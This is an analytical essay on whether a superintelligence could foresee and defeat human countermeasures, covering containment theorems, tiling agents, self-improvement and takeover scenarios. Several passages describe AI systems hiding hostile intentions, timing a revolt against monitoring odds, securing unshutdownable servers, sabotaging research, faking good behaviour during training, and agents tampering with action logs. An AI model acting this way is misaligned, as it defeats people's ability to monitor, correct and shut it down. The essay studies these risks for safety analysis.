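The attacks on KataGo refute the general idea that a system far better than people must have a counter to every plan, but not the strong claim about a superintelligence, which might lack KataGo's blind spots. Testing a defender without KataGo's main disadvantages would provide better evidence. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting a program learn during play, so that it can respond while an attacker is still searching for a weakness. If new attackers kept beating a program that could learn during play, explain its own mistakes and prevent anyone from copying it, the strong claim would look much less plausible.

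Evidence for the claim would be harder to get. Wang and colleagues think that with much more training against attackers, KataGo might take too much computing to exploit. Researchers could test this by comparing the computing needed for a successful attack with that used to train the program. If that ratio rose steeply with each generation of programs, opponents with limited resources would have less and less chance of winning. This would support the weaker claim, but an undiscovered attack could still exist. To establish the strong claim even for Go, someone would have to prove that the program never loses from a position it could win or draw, as researchers did for checkers.

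Outside games, a single plan that defeated a superintelligence would disprove the strong claim that it could anticipate and counter every plan against it, unless the system had let the plan succeed to hide how much it knew.

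## Predicting a mind smarter than one's own

The claim that nobody could stop a superintelligence requires that the AI can foresee what people will do while people cannot foresee what it will do. If each side could predict the other equally well, people would see the AI's countermeasures coming and could change their plan or act before the AI was ready. Premise 3 covers only the AI's ability to foresee people's actions. Several writers have tried to prove that people could not foresee the AI's actions, and their reasoning also applies to an AI that builds a successor smarter than itself.

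### Vinge's principle

In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that science-fiction authors trying to imagine the far future were running into "an opaque wall". *Vinge's principle*, named after him, is that a less intelligent mind can't accurately predict all the decisions of a more intelligent one. For example, someone who could predict a chess champion's every move could play like a champion by making those moves.

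In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turns this idea into a proof by contradiction. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can predict a superintelligence's specific actions "precisely and consistently", even if they know its goals.

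At most, this argument shows that a less intelligent person can't predict every decision the system makes. Someone who predicts 99 out of 100 correctly can still be less intelligent than the system, because the one they miss may be the one that took more intelligence than they have. Many of a very capable system's decisions are also easy to predict. If a chess program has only one way to checkmate on the next move, a beginner who spots it knows what the program will play. Yampolskiy accepts that people could predict a superintelligence better than chance.

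It is also doubtful that anyone who can predict an AI's decisions must be as smart as the AI. Turing observed that a person with paper, a pencil, an eraser and strict discipline can carry out any computation. A clerk who had the AI's program and inputs could therefore work out its decisions without understanding them, but far more slowly than the AI. If the AI performed 10^15 steps a second and the clerk one, the clerk would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of the AI's thinking.

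A fast computer with a copy of the AI could predict the AI's responses by running the copy. The attacker that beat KataGo was not a strong player, but it could predict a much stronger one because it could look up KataGo's responses in a copy of KataGo's network. Yampolskiy's conclusion is therefore most convincing when applied to people who have no copy of the system and little time.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

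The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, didn't know which moves it would make. As Yampolskiy points out, they could predict only that it would try to win. Someone who can guess a chess program's next move one time in three has about a one in 12 billion billion chance of guessing 40 moves in a row, but can still be almost certain that the program will beat an amateur.

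As a system gets smarter, observers become less sure of its exact actions and more sure that it will achieve its goals. Some researchers call this *Vingean uncertainty*. Yudkowsky contrasts it with the unpredictability of a random number generator. Choosing a target by rolling a die also makes people hard to predict, but it doesn't improve their plans.

Knowing the likely outcome has some practical value. Yampolskiy himself accepts the instrumental convergence thesis, which suggests that a very capable AI would seek more computing power. A government that expects this can guard data centres and track chip sales without knowing how the AI will try to get that power. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, says that the laws of physics rule out some possibilities whatever the AI is like.

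General precautions fail if the AI finds a route that nobody thought to guard. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call an AI "strongly cognitively uncontainable" if it can win with options that people did not imagine, could not invent and would not understand even after glimpsing them. They mention the argument that people of the 10th century could not have contained those of the 20th, although the two were biologically the same. The comparison is suggestive, but the 20th century also had factories and armies, whereas one engineer sent back to the year 950 would know how a machine gun works but would not have one.

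None of this shows that the smarter side can predict the weaker one. Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system it is predicting. If the rule also implies that a smarter predictor is surprised less, KataGo's losses don't fit it. KataGo was the far better player, yet it often failed to predict its defeat until it was too late. A weaker mind can surprise a stronger one by trying things the stronger one never considers. A vet may have no idea which way a frightened cat will run, but can still catch it by closing the doors first, which requires control over the exits rather than a better understanding of cats.

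### The containment theorem

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use the theory of computation to argue that people could not reliably control a superintelligence. They call an AI containable if some strategy blocks its actions when there is reason to predict that they will harm people, and allows them otherwise. Such a strategy requires a test that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether running the program on that input will harm people.

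They prove that no such test exists, because it would solve the halting problem. The proof has three steps:

1. Take any program T and write a new program that first runs T and then does something harmful.
2. The new program reaches the harmful part only if T stops, so it is harmful exactly when T stops.
3. A perfect test for harm would therefore reveal whether T stops, and no method can do that for every T.

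Suppose T searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture about whole numbers and stops if it finds one. The new program is then dangerous only if the conjecture is false. A perfect test for harm would have to settle this conjecture and every other one of the same kind.

Testing a particular program may still be possible even though no single test works for all programs. Alfonseca and colleagues compared containment to identifying "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. No general method can do this. They noted that about 40 programs of one small size seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. Volunteers in the online Busy Beaver Challenge settled every case of that size in 2024.

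Engineers can also avoid arbitrary programs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI from parts and operations already proved safe, and forcing it to stop after a fixed number of steps. If the input also has a fixed length, people could in principle check the AI's response to every possible input, but in practice there are far too many. An input of 300 bits, or about 37 typed characters, has around 10^90 possibilities.

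Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A second program checks each output before anyone receives it and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This works for any AI that is certain to stop, because the checker examines what the AI has produced and doesn't have to predict it. They acknowledge that writing a correct checker is the hard part. They also warn that the guarantee may fail when developers run a model in a loop as an agent, because the checker approves only one output at a time, and several outputs that each look harmless could do damage together.

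Alfonseca and colleagues reply to proposals of this kind that the restrictions defeat the purpose of building a superintelligence. People want it to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, so it must take in the state of the world, which no checker can enumerate. They say that physically isolating it, for example inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals, would forgo its benefits. But isolation could prevent harm without any prediction, and their proof assumes that T does no harm while it runs because it is cut off from the outside world.

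The theorem is therefore a problem mainly for people who want to use a superintelligence safely. People who only want to stop one don't need to separate its harmful actions from its harmless ones, because shutting it down, if they still can, blocks both.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) disputes Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem on different grounds. They also appeal to Rice's theorem, under which no general method can decide any nontrivial question about what programs output for each input. Fox argues that containment depends on how a program works as well as on its output. Two programs might give identical answers while one briefly writes secret information into its memory, where an observer could read it. Rice's theorem doesn't cover such differences, so Fox considers the question open.

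This is mostly a disagreement about definitions. Fox agrees that containment is undecidable if it means only that the outputs do no harm, and suspects that it is undecidable under the broader definition too. Fox bases this suspicion on five experiments in which Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a chat window. In three of them, he persuaded the human "gatekeeper" to release him. These experiments are evidence about persuasion and have little to do with what computers can calculate.

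The containment theorem limits superintelligences as much as people. Fox argues that an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory could compute anything that any machine can, because it could simulate every process that known physics allows. A superintelligence would therefore also lack a general test for whether an unfamiliar program would harm it. Since neither side can have the test, the theorem can't establish the imbalance that the argument depends on.

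### An AI that builds a smarter AI

Vinge's principle also causes difficulties for an AI that improves itself. If the fifth generation of a system designs a more intelligent sixth, it can't predict everything the sixth will do. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who observes that an AI that switches on a more powerful AI faces the same control problem as people do. A successor with different goals could become an adversary of its maker that is smarter than any person.

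In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves a version of the containment theorem for systems that modify themselves. Even if such a system is certified safe now, no algorithm can determine in every case whether it will still be safe after its next modification. He accepts that people can verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, but replies to Melo and colleagues that a useful guarantee must also cover whatever the system turns itself into.

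Appointing a second AI to supervise the first doesn't solve this. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any AI able to audit a general intelligence must be one itself, so it needs a supervisor too, and so on without end.

As with the original theorem, an AI could get around his result by making only those changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita thinks all such measures sacrifice generality, speed or certainty. An AI restricted in this way would probably improve more slowly, but it wouldn't necessarily stop improving.

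### Tiling agents

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied *tiling agents*, AIs that build successors similar to themselves, which build similar successors in turn, like a tile pattern repeating across a floor. Even if such an agent insists on proofs, it can't foresee its successor's exact actions, so it has to approve the successor's design instead.

Suppose a cautious AI acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, using a fixed set of axioms and rules called T. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same policy and also uses T. It might reason like this:

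1. The successor will act only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
2. Everything that T proves is true.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The AI can't prove step 2 using T. If it could, it could also prove that T never leads to a false statement such as 0 = 1, and therefore that T is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

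Löb's theorem, a related result, shows that T can prove "if T proves this statement, then the statement is true" only for statements that T already proves. The AI could therefore vouch for its successor's actions only by proving each of them safe itself. But it can't check them individually, because it built the successor to find actions it couldn't think of. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the *Löbian obstacle*.

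The AI could instead give its successor a weaker set of axioms, which T may be able to prove trustworthy. That successor would have to give the next one still weaker axioms, so each generation would reason less powerfully than the one before, although self-improvement is supposed to make each generation more capable.

The obstacle applies only to agents that demand proof, and AI developers don't work that way. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2026) reports that recent coding agents that edit their own software concentrate on versions with high scores on programming tests, on the assumption that those versions will lead to further improvements. An AI could choose its successors with similar tests. But such scores measure skill and give little evidence of whether a successor has kept its maker's goals.

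Small risks also accumulate over many generations. If each new system had a 2% chance of acquiring importantly different goals, the chance that the original goals would survive 50 generations would be 0.98^50, or about 36%. An AI that cared about its goals would therefore have a reason to hesitate before creating a successor.

### Salib's argument that AI would not want to improve itself

The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, develops this hesitation into an objection to runaway self-improvement. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" metaphorically, for systems that act as if they had such states. He argues that an improved AI threatens the original for the same reasons that a superintelligence would threaten people. If proponents are right that giving a powerful AI the intended goals is hard, a capable AI should recognize this and decline to build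 one. The objection bears on premise 2, because improvements can't compound if AI systems refuse to make them.

An AI could copy its goals into its successor, but Salib gives several reasons why this could fail. For example, an AI might get credit only for the paper clips it makes itself. A successor with a copy of that goal would get credit only for its own paper clips, so the two would compete for metal.

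Sharing a single goal wouldn't necessarily help, because AI systems often learn something slightly different from what their training rewards. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so the AI learned to collect all of them. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal. A successor with the same reward might come to value casting because it is more efficient, and the first AI would regard that successor as a failure.

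Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which AI acquires three capabilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor, meaning reliably giving it the maker's goals.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, recognition, alignment | Improves itself until it sees the risk, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, recognition | Improves itself without pausing | High |
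| Recognition, improvement, alignment | Waits until it can align successors | Low |
| Recognition, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Alignment, recognition, improvement | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, improvement, recognition | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

He thinks it by far the most likely that recognition will come first, then improvement, then alignment, because that order runs from the easiest task to the hardest. Most people can understand why a smarter machine might be dangerous, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". People would then have time to solve alignment first.

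Events since 2024 fit the order in which Salib expected AI abilities to emerge better than they fit his prediction that progress would level off. He wrote that GPT-4 could explain the risk but was not yet very good at AI research, and models now do a growing share of that research. Alignment remains unsolved, yet progress has not levelled off, and METR's assessment suggests that it has sped up at Anthropic.

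### Why an AI might build a successor anyway

An AI might solve alignment soon after it learns to improve itself. Salib answers that if AI usually solved alignment first, the problem would have to be easier than improving AI, and people would probably solve it soon as well. But even if an AI delayed improving itself until it solved alignment, the pause could be too short to help people. An AI somewhat better at research than people might need six months to solve a problem that would take them ten years. It would then know how to pass on its own goals, and it could keep the method secret.

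An AI could also avoid much of the problem by running more copies of itself or moving to faster chips. Salib objects that copies with self-centred goals would become rivals, and that people might notice an AI building a chip factory. But copies that all wanted the same result, such as keeping a particular network running, would have less reason to fight. Salib concedes that people could run millions of human-level systems that together amounted to something like a superintelligence.

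The most damaging reply is that developers, not AI systems, decide whether to build the next model. Competing companies already direct AI to do this work, and they can retrain a model that refuses. The loop does not require the systems doing the research to have any interest in the outcome. Salib excludes AI tools that have no model of their own goals from his definition of self-improvement, though he calls their use to improve AI "a serious danger".

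Salib suggests that reluctant AI systems might cooperate to stop people from continuing AI research. They could corrupt data, insert bugs into code or damage hardware. There might be only a few such systems, and they might be able to inspect each other's code, which would make it easier for them to trust one another than it is for rival governments. But this possibility is not very reassuring, because if AI systems could secretly halt the world's AI research, people would already have lost control of an important part of their future.

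Even an AI that is free to refuse to build a successor might still build one. It might care only about finishing its current task, not about what its successor wants. Or it might expect its developers to replace it whatever it does. If their next model has a 1% chance of sharing its goals and a successor of its own design has a 30% chance, building the successor is the better choice, even though that successor probably won't share its goals either.

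Some evidence suggests that current models can think about the goals of later ones. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports an observation by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception. In ordinary behavioural tests, the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that its actions might become training material and so influence how future models behave. Nobody had prompted it to, and the tests did not mention training. In some cases, its decisions took into account that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later.

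This is only a small part of what Salib's argument requires. GLM-5.3 was not designing a successor or refusing to help with one, and the goals it protected seemed to be the ones it inferred its developers intended. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit came from attempts during training to work out what would earn reward. If so, it may not reflect any lasting concern for future models.

The same kind of reasoning could make AI systems harder to predict. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could behave well during training so that training leaves those goals intact, and then pursue them after release. People who judged the model by its record would wrongly expect it to keep behaving well. An AI that relied on tests to choose its own successor could also be fooled.

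## From foresight to control of events

Premise 4 is that an AI would have the means and the time to counter the plans it foresaw. Foresight alone would not be enough, just as a prisoner may know exactly when the guards will come and still be unable to leave the cell. The AI would also need a way to act on the world, the necessary materials, and enough time and freedom from interference to finish. Intelligence helps with all of these, but how much it helps depends on what the AI already has access to.

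### What an AI can reach

Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, divides any dangerous agent into a "central system", which does the thinking, and "peripheral systems", such as weapons and laboratories, through which it acts. Words count as a peripheral system, because they can move people to do things. A central system with no peripherals is harmless however intelligent it is. Sotos compares it to a patient with locked-in syndrome, who can think but can't move or speak.

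Peripheral systems can be deadly with little or no intelligence behind them. Smallpox has no intelligence, yet Sotos blames it for the fall of the Aztec civilisation. Stalin was not a superintelligence, but the Soviet security apparatus enabled him to kill a million people in 1937 and 1938, which he could not have done in Switzerland. Sotos therefore advises people to assume that whatever controls these systems may be hostile, and to limit the damage the systems can do. The United States has worked for decades to ensure that no unauthorised person can launch its nuclear weapons. The networks that supply food, water and energy have no comparable protection, although many connect to the internet.

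AI companies are giving their systems more ways to act. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* quotes OpenAI as saying that it uses code-running agents to train, evaluate and secure future models. Those agents already have access to the process that produces their successors, which matters more to this argument than whether they have robots.

Sotos also argues that even a perfect plan can take time to carry out. He imagines a machine that becomes superintelligent within minutes and immediately works out how to resist every human attack. If its plan requires the DNA sequence of every person, or a radio transmitter every thousand feet around the world, it has to wait until these are in place. He calls this wait a "vulnerability window", during which people who have prepared could still thwart the plan.

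The length of the window depends on the plan. Sotos's examples need enormous quantities of goods, but a clever AI would look for a plan that needed very little. In Yudkowsky's scenario, laboratories deliver the first proteins within seventy-two hours. An AI that took over existing weapons might not need to wait for any goods, which is one reason Sotos wants people to secure those weapons first. People would also have to know that the window was open, and a factory that receives a large order for transmitters from an ordinary-looking company has no reason to refuse it.

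### Whether one more dangerous agent matters

Sotos tries to calculate how much risk a superintelligence would add to a world in which many people could already cause a catastrophe. Suppose that N agents are able to end civilisation, that each has a probability P of doing so in any given year, and that they act independently. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is

(1 − P)^(N × y)

Setting this equal to one half gives the median lifetime of civilisation, in years:

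ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P))

If 3,000 molecular biologists each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, its median lifetime would be 231 years. Adding one more biologist would shorten that by 28 days. The loss from each newcomer shrinks roughly with the square of the number of people who can already end civilisation. Sotos concludes that the first superintelligence might be no more significant than the 3,001st biologist.

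This comparison works only if the superintelligence is about as dangerous as one biologist. Sotos also considers a far more dangerous one, with a 5% chance per year of ending civilisation, which makes it equivalent to about 50,000 biologists. His formula then gives a very different result:

| People able to end civilisation | Median lifetime | Loss from one more such person | Median lifetime with the 5% superintelligence |
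|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days | 13 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 7 hours | 8.5 years |
| 180,000 | just under 4 years | 11 minutes | 3 years |

The superintelligence adds little only in the last row, where people are already likely to destroy civilisation within a few years. Sotos thinks the world is heading towards that situation. His figure of 180,000 counts the people who published at least five articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He expects that at least 50,000 people will be able to end civilisation before any software has that goal.

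But the one-in-a-million chance is an assumption. If 180,000 people had each posed that risk since 2015, civilisation would have had only about a 14% chance of surviving until 2026. Its survival is weak evidence that the true risk is lower, and the lower the risk from humans, the more the superintelligence matters. If each of 3,000 biologists had a one-in-100-million chance instead, the 5% superintelligence would cut the median lifetime from about 23,000 years to less than 14.

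The assumption that agents act independently is also doubtful. A superintelligence could teach people dangerous techniques or trick them into helping it. If it doubled the danger from each of the 3,000 biologists, the median lifetime would fall from 231 years to 116, even if the AI never attacked anyone itself. It could also lower the risk from people, since it would have a reason to stop them from wrecking power stations if it still depended on humans to run them.

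The formula also applies the same risk to every year, whereas an AI that waited until it was strong would pose almost no danger for years and then a great deal. Sotos's practical advice still holds despite all of these objections, because securing laboratories and networks protects against hostile people as well as hostile AI.

### An advantage large enough to win

Bostrom's *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead big enough for world domination, doesn't require perfect foresight. An army with a hundred times its enemy's strength can walk into several ambushes and still win the war. Because the advantage is relative to the opposition, an AI could gain it by growing stronger or by weakening its opponents, and could lose it if they caught up.

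Even a very large lead may not bring control of events. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a similar distinction when discussing rival states. A country with an AI-enabled cyberweapon could suddenly destroy a rival's critical infrastructure, but the rival might still be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. To gain what the paper calls a "strategic monopoly", the first country would also have to remove that threat, perhaps by finding every nuclear submarine or building a missile defence that works. Likewise, an AI that was brilliant at hacking might be able to do immense harm but not to survive the response.

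Saying that an AI would have a decisive advantage doesn't explain how it would get one. In the 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI systems could win through numbers even if their abilities were only roughly human.

Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, and his calculation relies on this difference. He supposes that the first AI able to do any remote worker's job arrives around 2036. The computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could find ways to run more copies on each computer, until they numbered in the billions. Many might have the skills of highly paid scientists and engineers.

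*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives a more recent and much lower estimate: once AI reaches expert level at AI research, one leading company's present computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if running costs stay about the same. That is far more than the thousands of researchers such a company employs, but humans would still greatly outnumber a few million AI workers. The AI workers would need time to catch up, and people could interfere during that time.

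Karnofsky agrees that people's ability to switch computers off would make things harder for the AI systems, but he expects the systems to look for a "headquarters" where nobody can shut them down. They could pay, deceive or threaten people into renting servers for them. They could also fake a company's records so that its servers appeared to be doing useful work. Once a headquarters had enough weapons or human allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

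Karnofsky's argument requires the AI systems to work together, but not to predict what people will do next. He assumes from the start that they will cooperate, which is a large assumption. If half of the AI systems helped people instead, neither side would have an obvious advantage in numbers. Barak and Edelman would reject the assumption because they expect people to have capable AI on their side.

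The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 provides some evidence that AI systems can cooperate without permission. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the break-in involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work on their tests in isolation. They coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This was still far from a revolt, because the agents were working on a test they had been given, and people discovered what they had done.

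### Choosing when to fight

An AI that intended to take control could choose when the conflict began. In Karnofsky's scenario, hostile AI systems behave well most of the time, and people respond by building more of them and giving them more responsibility. He compares them to a population that does not rise up until it has a real chance of winning.

Suppose an AI would have a 20% chance of winning an open conflict today and a 90% chance in a year. Suppose also that people have a 3% chance of discovering its intentions each month, and that it would lose if they did. The AI would have about a 69% chance (0.97^12) of staying hidden for the whole year, so waiting would give it a 62% chance of winning. If the monthly chance of discovery were 15%, waiting would give it only a 13% chance of winning, and it would do better to attack immediately. Better monitoring would therefore cut its best chance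 of winning from 62% to 20%, but might also make the conflict start sooner.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs, including isolated cases of AI systems causing trouble, but doubts they would make the world stop using AI. Events in 2026 fit this expectation. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had behaved in ways outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most had caused no known harm outside the companies, and a warning sign is hard to act on when it resembles thousands of harmless incidents. Both companies went on developing AI.

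Once a conflict began, speed would favour the AI in some fields more than others. Defenders against hacking could use AI that works as fast as the attackers' AI. Biological defence is slower, because a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Even if AI sped up the design of both viruses and vaccines, people could still fall further behind.

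People would also have to agree on what to do. Some governments might doubt that the threat was real, or suspect that a rival had invented it to get them to shut down their own AI. Shutting down computers that run hospitals, banks and armies would cause serious harm, and each country would prefer others to go first. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could recruit allies by promising better treatment to those who helped them, which would give people another reason to hold back.

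The weaker claim therefore doesn't require an AI to anticipate ingenious plans, because people would probably try obvious things against an opponent that had chosen the moment and prepared for such attempts. This case is persuasive if the AI can stay hidden while it gathers the means to act and if most other AI systems don't help people. It is much less persuasive if people discover the AI early, while it still depends on a few data centres.

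### When one success is enough

In the example of the three guards, the AI's opponents had to succeed only once. In a real conflict, one success would be enough if it destroyed the only copy of the AI or all the computers that could run it, but not if other copies survived and could start again.

Suppose people have a 90% chance of finding and disabling any particular copy, independently of the others. Their chance of eliminating every copy would be 90% if there were one, 35% if there were ten, and 0.5% if there were fifty.

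However, the copies might all share a flaw, just as several Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. One method of attack could then disable every copy it reached. An AI could reduce this danger by varying the copies, but they might then develop different goals and become rivals.

A surviving copy also needs chips and electricity to do anything, so people might not have to find every copy. Suppose each successful attack destroys half of an AI's computing power, and the AI can double what remains every two months. People would have to succeed six times a year just to stop it from growing. Some attacks could fail, but people would have to keep attacking for as long as any copy survived.

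The AI might also get more than one attempt. A failed takeover would harm it only if people recognised the attempt and responded, and even a successful takeover would not be final if people could later recover. The balance would probably change over time. At first, one raid on a data centre might be enough to stop the AI, but once it had spread, people might have to defeat it repeatedly, because it would need only one lasting success.

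### Plans that begin before the threshold

People's best opportunities may therefore come before AI progress passes the acceleration threshold, and the argument doesn't cover plans they carry out by then. If governments limited computing power so strictly that no superintelligence ever existed, there would be none to foresee or counter their plan. Sotos goes further, writing that the best defence is a civilisation that can't build a superintelligence at all.

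Some plans begin before the threshold but have to work after it. Engineers might install an off switch while an AI was weak, but a later version could disable the switch or persuade its operator not to use it. The engineers also could not keep the switch secret for long if they had described it in documents that the AI could read.

Other preparations make changes that an AI would have to work to undo. A water company can disconnect its pumps from the internet, and a government can stockpile medical supplies. An AI might anticipate both measures perfectly and still have fewer ways to cause harm. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends that governments agree on ways to pause AI research at particular data centres, and consider requiring companies to test the most capable research systems on isolated networks. It also warns that legal and physical safeguards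 can take years to build, so people who waited for clear proof of danger might not finish them in time.

A proponent might reply that people won't make such expensive preparations while the danger still seems speculative. This is a reasonable prediction about politics, but it doesn't support the claim that a superintelligence would defeat the preparations if people made them.

### Sabotage between states

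Hendrycks and colleagues think that governments may stop each other before anyone builds a superintelligence. If one country tried to use AI to dominate the world, its rivals would fear that it might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and have them at its mercy. They could respond by threatening to sabotage the project.

The proposal is called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any attack would bring devastating retaliation. The sabotage could range from secretly corrupting a training run to bombing a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues consider such sabotage relatively easy and say the leading AI powers are already in this kind of standoff. If they are right, a country that expected sabotage might never try to gain dominance.

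Two Cold War cases show that people contemplate extreme measures when a rival is about to gain a powerful weapon. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. But neither attack took place, and the Soviet Union and China both built nuclear arsenals. A threat of sabotage has to be credible, and leaders may lose their nerve before carrying it out.

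One difficulty is detection, since satellite images can show a new data centre but not a better algorithm running on old chips. Companies also use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, so research could become highly automated without outsiders noticing. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list surveillance of rival projects among the "wicked problems" of deterrence, which have no clear test of success and need constant attention.

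Even a good spy agency would raise false alarms. Suppose one in ten large AI projects is a bid for dominance, and the agency identifies 90% of those but also wrongly suspects 10% of the others. Out of 100 projects, it would flag nine dangerous ones and nine harmless ones. If its country sabotaged every flagged project, half of the attacks would be mistakes.

A country also has to decide when to act. Suppose it takes three months to detect a project, confirm the danger and prepare an attack. If AI progress had become ten times as fast, the project would make as much progress in those three months as it used to make in two and a half years. By then the AI might have copied itself elsewhere, and destroying its data centre would no longer be enough. Acting earlier avoids this problem but increases the risk of attacking a harmless project.

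Sabotage might also start a war. A government whose data centre explodes may retaliate without knowing whether the attacker meant to stop one project or begin a larger campaign. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that countries state in advance what they will do at each stage of a crisis, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. These measures would reduce misunderstandings, but Hendrycks and colleagues also count defining and signalling the limits among the wicked problems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also warns that the prospect of one state gaining a decisive lead could tempt rivals to strike first.

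Deterrence works on people who know what they are doing and can decide to stop. In Burtsev's model, a laboratory could cross the acceleration threshold without noticing, and a threat would do little to prevent that. Sabotage could still destroy the project if a rival understood the danger before the laboratory did.

### How much warning people would have

How much time people have for any of these responses depends on how long it takes to produce each improved model. Training a leading model can take three months or more, but developers can shorten that time by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has already doubled in speed, people who plan their responses around the old pace have half as much time as they think.

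In September 2026, a group that included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft warned in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once such an explosion begins, "the window for action may close". The paper cites estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to research effort. If research were fully automated, returns above 1 would make progress accelerate. If the returns stayed as high as estimated and nothing else slowed it, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

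The warning is conditional. As Olson notes, its authors consider an explosion far from certain, and slow training runs or a shortage of computing power could prevent it. They add that AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before it is superhuman in general, which would give people more time. They think the window may close because governments are slow and because people who take less part in AI research may lose the skill to notice problems. Neither reason requires an AI that anticipates every human response.

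Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed deliberately lengthening the generation time. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation, including a speed limit on self-improvement. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait.

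BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself adopted a wait of only 14 days. Even if every other step took no time, that wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, whereas a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six. If each generation were twice as capable as the last, 26 generations would multiply capability by about 67 million, and four to six would multiply it by 16 to 64.

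The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates how much extra time the 14-day rule would provide. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models would be enough to put AI beyond the company's control. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, or less than three months, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. Häggström calls his assumptions optimistic, and one of them is that no progress happens during the waits. If the company's older models continued the research then, the real delay would be shorter.

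Häggström thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop even if its competitors don't, and criticises Amodei for being unwilling to adopt the longer waits without guarantees that rivals will do the same. Amodei responds to such demands by arguing that a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because AI will bring great benefits. Their disagreement illustrates the coordination problem that the weaker claim relies on, since both believe that AI is dangerous but disagree about whether to act alone.

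A waiting period also gives useful warning only if people can discover something during it. Two weeks of good behaviour would show little about a model that would behave well for a year before misbehaving. BNN Bloomberg reports that Anthropic has separately delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The length of that delay therefore depends partly on results, although Anthropic itself judges whether they are good enough.
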